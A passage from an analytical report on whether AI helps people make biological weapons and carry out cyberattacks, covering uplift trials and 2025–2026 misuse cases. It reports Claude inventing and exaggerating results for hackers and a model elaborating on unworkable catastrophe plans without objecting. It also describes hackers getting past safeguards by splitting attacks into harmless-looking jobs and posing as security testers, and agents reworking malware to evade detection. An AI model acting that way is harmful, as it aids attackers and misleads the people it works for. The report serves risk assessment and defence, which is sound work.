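SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, likewise argues in an essay that the tacit knowledge barrier is overstated and that models can supply much of the missing knowledge. SecureBio helped create the virology troubleshooting test on which OpenAI's o3 outscored most experts. Without a model, a novice would need an experienced colleague to help with troubleshooting.

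*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced a set of questions for measuring dangerous knowledge in AI models, also treats troubleshooting as a form of tacit knowledge that written questions can test. It answers the objection that equipment and materials are the real bottleneck by noting that automation and outsourcing could make both easier to get. Knowledge can also help someone work around a lack of equipment or materials, so the knowledge barrier and the material one aren't fully separate.

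Part of this dispute is about what "tacit" means. Bleek defines tacit knowledge as knowledge that nobody can convey in words, so by definition a language model can't supply it. Brent, McKelvey and SecureBio are mostly concerned with knowledge that people could put into words but usually don't, such as why a particular experiment tends to fail. A model may well have learned a lot of this from papers, manuals and online discussions. Steady hands and the ability to notice when a culture looks wrong are harder to get from text, though a model that can interpret photographs might help with the second.

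### Adapting advice to local conditions

The main reply to Brent and McKelvey is that good general advice still has to be adapted to a particular laboratory. The staff at Stepnogorsk had instructions from people who had already succeeded and still needed years. A novice with a chatbot would face the same problem with worse equipment and no experienced colleagues. George Mason University's summary adds that new tools, including AI, create new problems that take new expertise to solve.

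This reply was stronger when models could give only general instructions. A user can now adapt advice to local conditions by describing what went wrong, asking for a likely cause, trying the suggested fix and reporting back, as often as necessary. This works only if the user notices the right details and reports them accurately, which beginners often fail to do. A chatbot also can't make colleagues trust each other or persuade a leader like Asahara to accept bad news, though an attacker working alone wouldn't have those problems.

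*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the language models then available did not meaningfully increase the risk of a biological attack compared with internet access alone. That conclusion is now two years old, and the paper's other main point has held up better. Access to information is only one part of the path to harm, and researchers had neither detailed models nor data showing how much the overall risk rises when attackers have better information.

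Brent, McKelvey and SecureBio would need more than high scores on written questions to show that the barrier has fallen. They would need evidence that beginners with a model can complete a long sequence of practical tasks, with harmless stand-ins for dangerous agents, in a laboratory that nobody has set up for them. Those beginners would have to do clearly better than beginners who have only the internet, and come close to trained scientists.

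Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's side would need to show that beginners using the best current models still fail, and that they fail because of poor technique, missed warning signs or bad teamwork. If they fail because the model's advice is wrong, the next model may solve the problem. Her side would also need to explain why a skilled person working without a team couldn't use AI to fill the few gaps in his knowledge. Researchers have begun laboratory trials that test parts of this dispute.

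### How much one failed group can prove

Aum's failure is often cited as evidence that biological terrorism is very hard, but it is only modest evidence. Suppose we are equally confident in two views, one that a group like Aum has a 10% chance of success and the other that it has a 50% chance. Failure was 90% likely on the first view and 50% likely on the second, so it favors the first by 1.8 to 1 and should raise our confidence in that view from 50% to about 64%. Aum's repeated attacks add little evidence, because the same people were behind them and the attacks shared many of the same flaws.

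Aum was also an unusual group. Its members looked into earthquake machines and giant mirrors in space, and another group might be more practical. But few groups would have as much money or face police as slow to investigate. The Japanese police were "remarkably lax", according to Danzig's study, yet even their occasional actions made the sect shut down its weapons work several times. A group today would probably face closer surveillance, but it would also have AI models and better commercial laboratory services.

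The evidence about Aum has gaps. Endo, who knew most about the biological program, refused to speak to Danzig's team. Other members were recalling events from many years earlier, and some of their figures are hard to believe, such as those implying that the botulinum program produced 450 metric tons of liquid. We can be confident that the biological attacks failed, since nobody fell ill, but the reasons are much less certain.

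Danzig compared the danger from violent cults to Russian roulette, because most of their schemes fail and then one works. Aum kept trying after every failure until it killed people with sarin, a chemical weapon. An equally persistent group with better advice might not need to switch from biological to chemical weapons.

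## Trials of AI help in biology

Two studies published in February 2026 measured how much AI helps beginners in biology, with different results. In one, people solving problems at a computer did much better with AI models than with the internet alone. In the other, people worked in a laboratory for eight weeks, and those with AI were no more likely to finish the main tasks. Both studies used the leading models of mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so the difference must come mainly from the tasks, the people or how they used the models.

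### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments on problems from eight benchmarks. "In silico" means on a computer, and "dual-use" describes knowledge that can serve both peaceful and harmful purposes. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest problems.

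Ten participants had backgrounds such as English, philosophy and political science. They answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 had science or engineering backgrounds and could program. They worked on the long coding problems, usually one each, with or without AI.

Zhang and colleagues write that AI made novices 4.16 times as accurate, but this figure is a ratio of odds, where

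odds = p / (1 − p)

and p is the share of answers that are right. Without AI, p was about 5%, so the odds were 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, which means an accuracy of about 18%. Working from unrounded data, the researchers put it at just over 17%, so accuracy rose about three and a half times. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87, which corresponds to an accuracy with AI of roughly 12% to 27%. Even the low end would be a large improvement, though most answers would still be wrong.

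On the virology troubleshooting test where o3 had outscored most experts, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it. Experts working without AI scored 22.2%. Novices with AI also beat the experts on two of the other three benchmarks with expert scores. The comparison probably favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. On a molecular biology test, a model working alone scored 49.2%, while novices with AI scored 25.3%. The novices evidently missed some of what the models knew because they asked poor questions or rejected good answers. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a general test on which novices with AI beat every model. But a few participants had found questions from that test online, so this result may be weak evidence.

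Novices were also overconfident in their answers. When those with AI said they were 100% sure, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for those without it. Overconfidence has few consequences in a test, but in a laboratory it could lead a novice to spend weeks on an experiment that could not work.

AI gave no advantage on one of the eight benchmarks, a long virology design problem. Novices scored 53.4% with AI and 58.2% without it. Everyone had received the published paper that contained most of what they needed, which Zhang and colleagues think made the task one of reading rather than searching for information. The result is uncertain because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer. If their explanation is right, AI helps much less when the comparison group already has good written material.

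Nearly 90% of the participants who used AI gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. The results for written questions come from only ten people, and some participants had experience testing language models. The study is therefore better evidence that AI can greatly improve a beginner's answers than of how much it would help a typical beginner.

### Novices in a laboratory

None of this established whether a beginner could do hands-on work with AI's help. The evaluation organization METR (2026) describes that gap as the reason for the second study, which the research nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. It was a wet-lab trial, meaning that people worked by hand with biological samples. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account.

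The trial had 153 participants, most of them undergraduates. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before learning which group they were in.

Participants then worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The staff set goals without explaining how to reach them, and participants had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from. The developers' safety filters were off, so the results reflect what the models could do without them.

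There were five tasks, all using low-risk materials. Hong and colleagues treated three as the core, because they resemble the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Success on all three was the trial's main outcome. The success rates for single tasks come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring out small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
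| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring an amount of RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only four people with AI and five without it completed all three core tasks. Outside forecasters had expected 27% and 12%.

The best result for AI was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. If AI had made no difference, chance would have produced a gap this large in its favor about 6% of the time, slightly above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the corresponding probability was 2.5%. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner.

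This is suggestive because the task depends on tacit knowledge, such as keeping cells free of contamination and judging by eye whether they are healthy. But the researchers tested only for a benefit from AI, and testing for harm as well would have roughly doubled those probabilities. They also tested several tasks without correcting for the greater chance that one would look significant by luck.

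The AI group also made more partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on every step except the final step of the DNA task. AI seems to have helped people start and get further, but not to have helped many more of them finish.

### What so few completions can rule out

The AI group's success rate on the core tasks was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible with AI cutting a beginner's chance of success by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Since 6.6% of the internet group succeeded, the interval corresponds to success rates with AI from under 2% to about 17%. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, its success rate would have been higher than the internet group's.

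Hong and colleagues chose the size of the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of participants would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it, but far fewer succeeded. At the success rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. It is decent evidence against a huge effect, such as half of all beginners succeeding with AI, but poor evidence against a moderate one.

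The researchers later pooled all five tasks in a single statistical model that accounts for differences in ability between people and uses the results on each task to inform the estimates for the others. They estimated that AI multiplies a beginner's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% probability that the true value is between 0.74 and 2.62. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35. The estimated probability that AI helped at all was 85.5% for a typical task and 77.8% for the core tasks.

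A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. They conclude that AI probably helps by no more than a factor of about 2.6 on an average task. That limit doesn't apply to a whole project, because gains on separate tasks can multiply. If AI raised the chance of success by a factor of 1.42 on each of three independent tasks, the chance of completing all three would rise by a factor of 1.42³, or about 2.9. This didn't happen in the trial, partly because AI gave no advantage in the DNA task.

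Individual ability also mattered a lot. If success at assembling DNA had been unrelated to success at producing the virus, we would expect about 3% of the AI group and 2% of the internet group to manage both. The actual figures were at least 5.2% and 6.6%, so the same people tended to succeed at both. The average result for all beginners may therefore be a poor guide to the results of the few most capable ones, who are more likely to succeed at making a weapon if they try.

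The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Active Site provided the laboratory, equipment and materials, which an attacker would have to find without arousing suspicion. The virus was generally simpler to make than influenza, and participants didn't have to combine the tasks into one continuous project. But they couldn't study outside the sessions or ask another person for help, and they had only 156 hours, while a determined attacker could keep trying for years.

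### Why the two studies differ

A wrong answer on a benchmark question lowers the score by a single point, but one wrong choice early in laboratory work can make all the later work useless, however carefully a person does it. Even if the advice was equally good in both studies, this difference could produce a large gain in correct answers and a small gain in finished laboratory work.

The internet group in the laboratory also had a good alternative to AI in YouTube. Both groups rated it more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show a movement that is hard to describe. Similarly, AI gave no advantage over a well-chosen paper on the virology design problem in Zhang and colleagues' study.

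People in the laboratory may also have used AI badly. Members of the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% of them never uploaded an image. However, those who used AI more or uploaded more images did no better at growing cells. Over the weeks, the AI group came to think less of AI's help, presumably because they had learned something about the quality of its advice, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

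### Wrong advice in the DNA task

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND examined that advice in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak et al., 2026). They used the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to find out where participants had gone wrong, starting with the DNA task. Before starting any hands-on work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable way to join them. This choice is a computational problem, so a good model should be able to solve it.

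According to the original analysis, 60 members of the AI group requested materials, and 56 of them requested the right ones. Only 12 completed the task, which is 21% of 56. Most people seemed to have known what to do but lacked the skill to do it.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right. They therefore checked the notebooks to see what each person had used in their last attempt. Twenty-seven had used a wrong combination, and another four had used the right pieces with the wrong method. That left 29 people with an approach that could have worked. Twelve of them succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on part could be as high as 41%.

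The transcripts show that the models often gave wrong advice and responded badly to poorly written prompts. Models from 2026 do not make these mistakes. SecureBio had already argued that the tacit knowledge barrier is overstated, so it had a reason to favor that conclusion. The notebooks are still good evidence of which materials people used.

This matters for the dispute over whether AI can replace experience, because a better model can fix bad advice more easily than poor technique. The original figures strongly suggested that poor technique caused the failures, whereas the corrected ones suggest that both did. Seventeen of the 29 people with a workable approach still failed.

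A rough calculation indicates how much the result could have changed with better advice. If all 60 people who requested materials had used a workable approach and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group would have completed the DNA task. That is 32%, compared with 18% of the internet group. In the actual trial, four of the 12 who completed the DNA task also completed the other two core tasks. At the same rate, eight of the 25 would have done so, or about 10% of the AI group.

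AI would then have looked clearly useful for assembling DNA, but nine out of ten beginners would still have failed at the whole sequence of tasks. This calculation may overestimate their success, because the people who chose a workable approach were probably more capable than those who didn't. It could also underestimate it, because a model that gives better advice on DNA would probably give better advice on the other tasks.

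Only about 18% of the internet group, who worked without AI, completed the DNA task. Bad AI advice can explain why AI gave no advantage, but not why the task was so hard for everyone. The reanalysis doesn't establish that beginners with newer models would succeed. They would still have to give the model the right information, follow its advice and notice when something looked wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' study, beginners failed to use much of the information the models could provide, even though the tasks involved no hands-on work.

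### The Los Alamos pilot

A smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government nuclear weapons laboratory, also found a slight advantage for AI (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*). The ten participants were employees with no wet-lab experience. Five used ChatGPT o1, a 2024 model, and the internet, while the other five used only the internet. Over about three days, they had to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein.

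On the first attempt, three people in the AI group and one in the internet group completed every step. After a second attempt, the totals were four in the AI group and three in the internet group. A laboratory test then confirmed the protein for three people in the AI group and two in the internet group. With five people in each group, a difference of one person could easily be due to chance.

Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so it is unknown how many people in either group would have finished alone. This help may have made the groups' results more alike. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that the internet group found the task too easy for the trial to reveal much uplift.

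The pilot is more useful for what the researchers saw while preparing it. They first tried a version of ChatGPT that accepted video and spoke to users. It often told people to press a red button on equipment that had none, and volunteers found it distracting. Switching to o1 seemed to fix the false instructions, but o1's answers were so long that reading them slowed people down. A model can therefore be capable in biology and still fail to guide someone through using a machine, although this evidence is old by AI standards.

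### Trials with trained biologists

AI developers have run several trials with more experienced people, though on paper instead of in a laboratory. Anthropic describes two in its April 2026 system card (a document on a model's capabilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview. The participants had doctoral-level training in biology but no background in biological weapons or defense. They used a version of the model without its usual safeguards.

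In the first trial, participants had 16 hours to write a complete procedure for making a difficult virus that scientists had already described in print. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any of which would ruin the procedure. The 12 participants who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, and the 10 who used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. The six who had only the internet wrote significantly worse procedures than the Mythos Preview group.

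No participant produced a complete procedure. The best one written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures, and all but two participants had at least four. Anthropic had decided beforehand that an average below 1.8 critical failures would be notable. It warned that even experts would find a perfect written procedure hard to carry out.

The trial is good evidence that AI improves what trained biologists write, but it is less useful for tracking progress between models. In an earlier trial, people using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than those using the newer Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.5 users had four days instead of three to use their 16 hours, and the groups were small, so the difference may not reflect the models at all.

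Mythos Preview working alone, with software that let it use more tools, averaged 4.0 critical failures. The biologists using it therefore did no better than the model by itself, much like the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study. The result also shows that a model can score well on a benchmark and still produce seriously flawed work. Mythos Preview scored 57.4% on virology questions with images, compared with 22.1% for experts, but the procedures it wrote still had three to five critical failures.

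In the second trial, ten biologists with similar training were asked to plan a biological catastrophe. No plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. Graders noticed that when a participant proposed an unworkable idea, the model sometimes elaborated on it without objecting. A model that does this might have encouraged a group like Aum Shinrikyo in its mistakes. But developers could train this behavior out, so it would be unwise to rely on it as a barrier.

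Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists to work with Mythos Preview and rate its help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, which meant the model gave specific, useful information and saved an expert meaningful time. Two biology specialists gave it a 3, comparable to consulting a knowledgeable colleague, and nobody gave it a 4. The specialists found it best at combining published research from several fields and worst at judging which ideas were practical.

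Anthropic has become more worried since then. It found it hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview could significantly help people with basic technical training make a known weapon. In June 2026, it treated the newer Claude Mythos 5 as having that ability. It judged that Mythos 5 fell short of Anthropic's higher threshold, which concerns new kinds of weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. These are expert judgments about the models' likely effects, which no trial has measured in a laboratory.

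### Tests of models from late 2026

No published wet-lab trial appears to compare people with and without help from a 2026 model. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described such trials as future work. Newer tests instead measure what the models can do on their own with laboratory data.

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested AI agents on 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories working on drug discovery and genomics. The agents received the information that each laboratory had at the time and had to say what to do next. Their answers were scored on 20 to 22 criteria drawn from the laboratory's actual decision. The best agents, running GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria.

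The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint often brought out the knowledge they needed, which suggests that a person who knows what to look for could get much more from the agents than a beginner could. The scores may be somewhat harsh, since a laboratory's choice isn't always the only reasonable one.

In the same month as the SecureBio and RAND reanalysis, OpenAI published a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in interpreting raw experimental data (*Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*). According to Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the company also had GPT-6.2 Astra plan and carry out work with harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. Such tests are quick enough to repeat for every new model. But a simulated laboratory has no human user, so it doesn't capture mistakes such as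 misreading a label or forgetting to mention that a sample looks cloudy.

### Whether novices are the right people to test

The case for testing novices is that there are so many of them. Very few people have the training to make a biological weapon, and most of them don't want to. If AI allowed anyone with a science degree to make one, there would be far more possible attackers. Some AI developers also define their thresholds in terms of novices.

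The case against is that novices start so far from success that even substantial help may not get them there. People with some training start closer, and they can tell when a model is wrong, ask better questions and supply the kind of hint that the agents needed in Reilly and colleagues' test. Experts write benchmark questions in the technical terms that get good answers, which Hong and colleagues give as one reason why strong benchmark scores didn't carry over to their participants.

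Experts may also have less to gain. The specialists who tested Mythos Preview reported that it helped users most in subjects they knew least about, though one cautioned that people may just not notice a model's mistakes outside their own field. Someone like Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters, already has the skill and doesn't need a model's help.

There is little direct evidence on whether AI helps experts or novices more. In early 2024, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students, all of whom planned on paper some of the steps in making a biological threat. On a ten-point scale, AI raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, and GPT-4 is now long out of date. In Active Site's trial, Hong and colleagues found no sign that AI's effect varied with participants'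 biology experience, but the trial can't settle the question because nearly all the participants had very little experience.

The choice of group also affects how large an effect looks. Suppose AI raises a novice's chance of success from 1% to 2% and a trained biologist's from 20% to 30%. The novice's chance doubles while the biologist's rises by half, but 100 attempts by novices would produce one additional success and 100 by biologists would produce ten. Which group adds more to the danger depends on how many people in each would try, and no laboratory trial can measure that.

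The most worrying people may be between the two groups, with scientific training but in the wrong specialty. Seiichi Endo, who ran Aum's biological program, was a virologist working with bacteria. Such a person already has general laboratory skill and may lack only a few pieces of knowledge, which AI is good at supplying. No published trial has yet tested whether AI helps people like this do laboratory work. Anthropic's trials used people much like this but asked them only to write plans, while Active Site had novices do the work by hand. Active Site has suggested extending its method to doctoral students.

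## How attackers have used AI, 2025–2026

Spies and criminals already use AI to hack real victims, whereas biologists have to measure its usefulness in trials. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls this the first documented cyberattack carried out at scale largely without human intervention. A year later, researchers had collected hundreds of cases of attackers using AI.

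### The November 2025 espionage campaign

The hackers targeted about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days tracing it, banning accounts as it found them. It confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions.

A person began each attack by entering a target. The group's own software then split the attack into small technical jobs and assigned them to several copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Each job looked legitimate on its own, and the hackers told Claude that they worked for security companies testing their clients' defenses. The agents mapped networks, looked for flaws, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data they took by its likely value to a spy. They used mostly free, publicly available security tools, so the group's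 main technical contribution was the software that coordinated the work.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours copying and sorting a database, and a person spent five to 20 minutes deciding what to keep. The person's share of the time in these examples was 1–14%, excluding the time the group spent building its software, choosing targets and using what it stole.

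Claude also made mistakes that slowed the hackers down. It often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. The hackers had to check everything it claimed, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

People made the important decisions. They chose the victims, approved the move from scouting to attacking, authorized the use of stolen passwords and decided which data to take. The group also seems to have passed its access to other teams for longer-term spying. In Horowitz's terms, it already had the organizational capital to use a new tool, and AI mainly replaced its technicians' labor.

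Nobody outside the group knows what it gained. As with Russia's spying in Ukraine, stealing a database is a technical success, but the value of the data depends on how the thieves' superiors use it.

### Criticism of Anthropic's account

Some security specialists thought Anthropic had overstated its case. They complained that it published no indicators of compromise (network addresses, file fingerprints and other traces that help defenders look for the same intruder). Security companies usually publish these with such reports, and without them outsiders couldn't check the break-ins or the attribution to China. Anthropic also corrected its first description of the attack's speed, from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

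Anthropic is a good source on Claude's part in the campaign because it holds the records of what the hackers asked the model to do. Its evidence is much weaker on who the hackers were and how much harm they did. The company has a commercial interest in the power of its models and in their use in defense, which its report recommends, but it also volunteered that Claude had made up results, which makes the model look less reliable.

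The claim that the attack ran largely without human intervention is true if measured by hours worked, but it is misleading because people approved each important step.

Later reports make the basic account more believable. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) includes indicators of compromise for several new cases. It describes the same way of working among every type of attacker Anthropic investigated, from state agencies to individuals. Google, a competitor, has described similar systems.

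### Where the evidence comes from

AI developers can see what attackers ask their models to do, but not what the same people do by hand or with another company's model. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The accounts were chosen because they had enough detail to classify the user's techniques, so people who asked for little are probably underrepresented, and people Anthropic never caught are missing.

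Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company selected the most notable and novel cases, which are not typical of misuse. None of the hacking cases involved Anthropic's most capable models, so these cases are a poor guide to what an attacker could do with the best AI available.

Google draws on evidence of misuse of its Gemini models, its tracking of hacking groups, and Mandiant's investigations. Mandiant sees the victim's side of an attack, but only when a victim hires it. Investigators often have to infer from the attacker's code whether AI wrote it. Some of Google's best evidence comes from servers that attackers left exposed on the internet, so careless attackers are probably overrepresented.

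Talos, the threat-research group of the American company Cisco, has a similar problem because it can collect prompt logs only from attackers who failed to protect their own machines. AI coding tools leave these logs on a user's computer, and they contain the attackers' requests in their own words. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) describes Talos's collection, which covers several companies' models.

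*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) is a public database of cases published by developers, security companies, governments and the press. By November 17, 2026, it listed 289 cases since January 2023, including deepfake frauds as well as break-ins. It graded each case on the evidence that attackers used AI, not on the harm they did, and rated 146 as confirmed, 110 as strong and 33 as suspected. Only 57 cases had two or more independent publishers, so most cases depend on a single organization's account.

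### From preparing attacks to carrying them out

Most of the people in Guru and colleagues' study used Claude to prepare for attacks. About 69% used it to develop tools, nearly always malware, while only 6.5% used it to move between computers inside a victim's network.

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, adding points for the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the observed or potential impact. Someone who built working malware but never used it could still score highly. So although the share of accounts with a medium score or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second, attacks didn't necessarily become more successful. Better detection may also explain part of the rise.

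Attackers were moving from preparation toward live operations, but their requests changed less than the risk scores did. Requests related to developing tools fell by 12% and those related to phishing by 8.6%, while requests related to looking up accounts inside a network rose by 8.9% and those related to automated data theft by 6.2%.

Google's reports show a similar trend. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers had begun to use malware that relied on AI while running, as a Russian group had done in Ukraine. In May 2026, the group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the first zero-day exploit, an attack on a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about, that it believed criminals had developed with AI. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool, but the intruder still needed a valid password.

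The exploit's code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity rating, so Google was highly confident that AI had helped write it. The criminals had planned to use it against many victims at once. Google worked with the software's maker to stop them, which may have prevented any attack.

In September, Google had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets, but it reported one in November. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system called exploit_agent that Google found on an exposed server. It monitored security updates to widely used software, identified the flaw each update fixed, wrote an exploit and launched it without waiting for a person. The victims appear to have been mainly French media, entertainment and education websites.

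Exploit_agent used flaws that already had fixes, so it threatened organizations that were slow to install updates. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that a note in the system's settings called it a pilot. The server also held stolen data, though other hacking scripts stored there may have taken some of it. The system automated finding and exploiting flaws, but people had built it and would still have to sell or use whatever it stole.

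The database shows the same trend over a longer period. The table counts AI as doing attack work if it ran any part of the attack instead of only assisting a person.

| Year | Reported cases | AI did attack work | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to November 17 | 177 | 79 | 45% |

Cases in which AI itself carried out attack work increased sixfold from 2025 to 2026, while cases in which it only assisted a person rose by less than half, from 67 to 98. Both increases are too large to ignore, but neither measures the growth in actual attacks, because *AI Hacking Incidents* counts published reports. Companies have been looking harder for AI use in attacks and publishing more about it. They are also more likely to write up an attack by an autonomous agent than another well-written phishing e-mail.

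### A credential theft in under six hours

In the second quarter of 2026, an attacker who was probably after money broke into an organization's cloud account, then built a team of AI agents from an ordinary coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions. Building and launching the operation took less than six hours, according to CyberInsider's summary of Google's September report.

The agents scanned other organizations for weaknesses and collected thousands of passwords and digital keys. They fixed problems themselves and kept changing the network addresses they used. Their traffic looked legitimate because it came from the first victim's account (SiliconANGLE, *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*, 2026).

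Google was impressed by how quickly one attacker had combined existing techniques and how little supervision the agents needed. The six hours exclude whatever the attacker later did with the credentials, and may also exclude the first break-in. A stolen password is valuable to a criminal only if it still works and opens an account worth entering, or if somebody will buy it.

The task suited AI agents unusually well. The attacker didn't need any particular victim, so a failed attempt mattered little and the agents could move on to the next target. The agents could also quickly test whether a password worked, which limits the damage from a model's tendency to invent results. In terms of Maschmeyer's trilemma, the attacker could give up control for speed and scale.

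### Failed attacks by AI agents

A case that became public in July 2026 had the opposite result. An attacker's AI-run attacks failed, while the same person's manual attacks succeeded. The comparison is useful because the attacker's skill, motive and experience were the same in both, but it isn't a controlled experiment. An attacker may give the agents the harder targets, or take over by hand only after finding an easy way in. One person's failure is also weak evidence of what someone with a better model or better instructions could do.

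Anthropic gives more detail on another attacker with mixed results, a Russian-speaking criminal it calls GTG-50020. The criminal had previously broken into hotel-booking and financial technology companies, taking about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim. In 2026 they turned to the AI industry and tricked one company's automated testing system into revealing its API keys, the codes that let software use a paid AI service. They then used similar techniques against about 30 AI companies in roughly four days.

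The criminal's stated goal was access to an unreleased Claude model. The criminal tried more than a dozen ways to get it, and all failed. Agents made it easy to try the same approach on many companies, and the criminal got valuable keys from one of them. But breaking into a single well-defended target required a method that worked on that target, and repeating one that had failed there didn't help.

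A Chinese-speaking group that Anthropic calls GTG-10007 shows a similar gap between what its agents studied and what it broke into. The group targeted about 50 organizations, including government agencies in several regions. Its automated research on network equipment found more than a dozen possible zero-day flaws in one month. Yet its members carried out hands-on intrusions only against victims in China. They may have chosen this, or they may have failed to get into the foreign networks.

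### Speed and stealth

The best-supported change is that AI makes attacks faster. Anthropic investigated criminals it suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. In one case, they went from one stolen developer credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they collected login tokens from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

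These cases have no matched group of attackers without AI for comparison. Automated attacks could already be fast, as WannaCry was in 2017. But WannaCry did the same thing to every computer, while an AI agent can adapt to each victim's systems, which used to require a person with time to study them.

Faster attacks give defenders less time to install updates. Otto reports that hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days after the developers of PHP, a programming language behind many websites, fixed two flaws on October 21, 2026. Most didn't work, and AI had probably written them. Defenders still have to spend time finding out which ones are real.

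Google counted 22 zero-day flaws that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. The timing is consistent with AI making flaws easier to find, but one month's count doesn't establish that. Researchers have also been finding and reporting more flaws, and Google doesn't know how most attackers discovered the ones they used.

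For now, many attackers gain speed but become easier to detect. Google found that the AI attack systems it studied "trade stealth for velocity" and leave recognizable traces, according to Markovic. This agrees with Maschmeyer's theory and with Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra was much better at attacking networks than at evading detection.

One Russian-speaking espionage group has started to get around this problem. Its AI agents tested the group's malware against security products and kept changing it until the products no longer detected it. Anthropic considers its evidence consistent with public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments associate with Russia's foreign intelligence service.

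In 2022, Russian hackers were slow to replace tools that defenders had discovered, which Bateman considered an important reason their campaign declined. AI may be removing that limit, but defenders can still spot an intruder by unusual behavior inside a network, whatever the malware looks like.

### More victims per attacker

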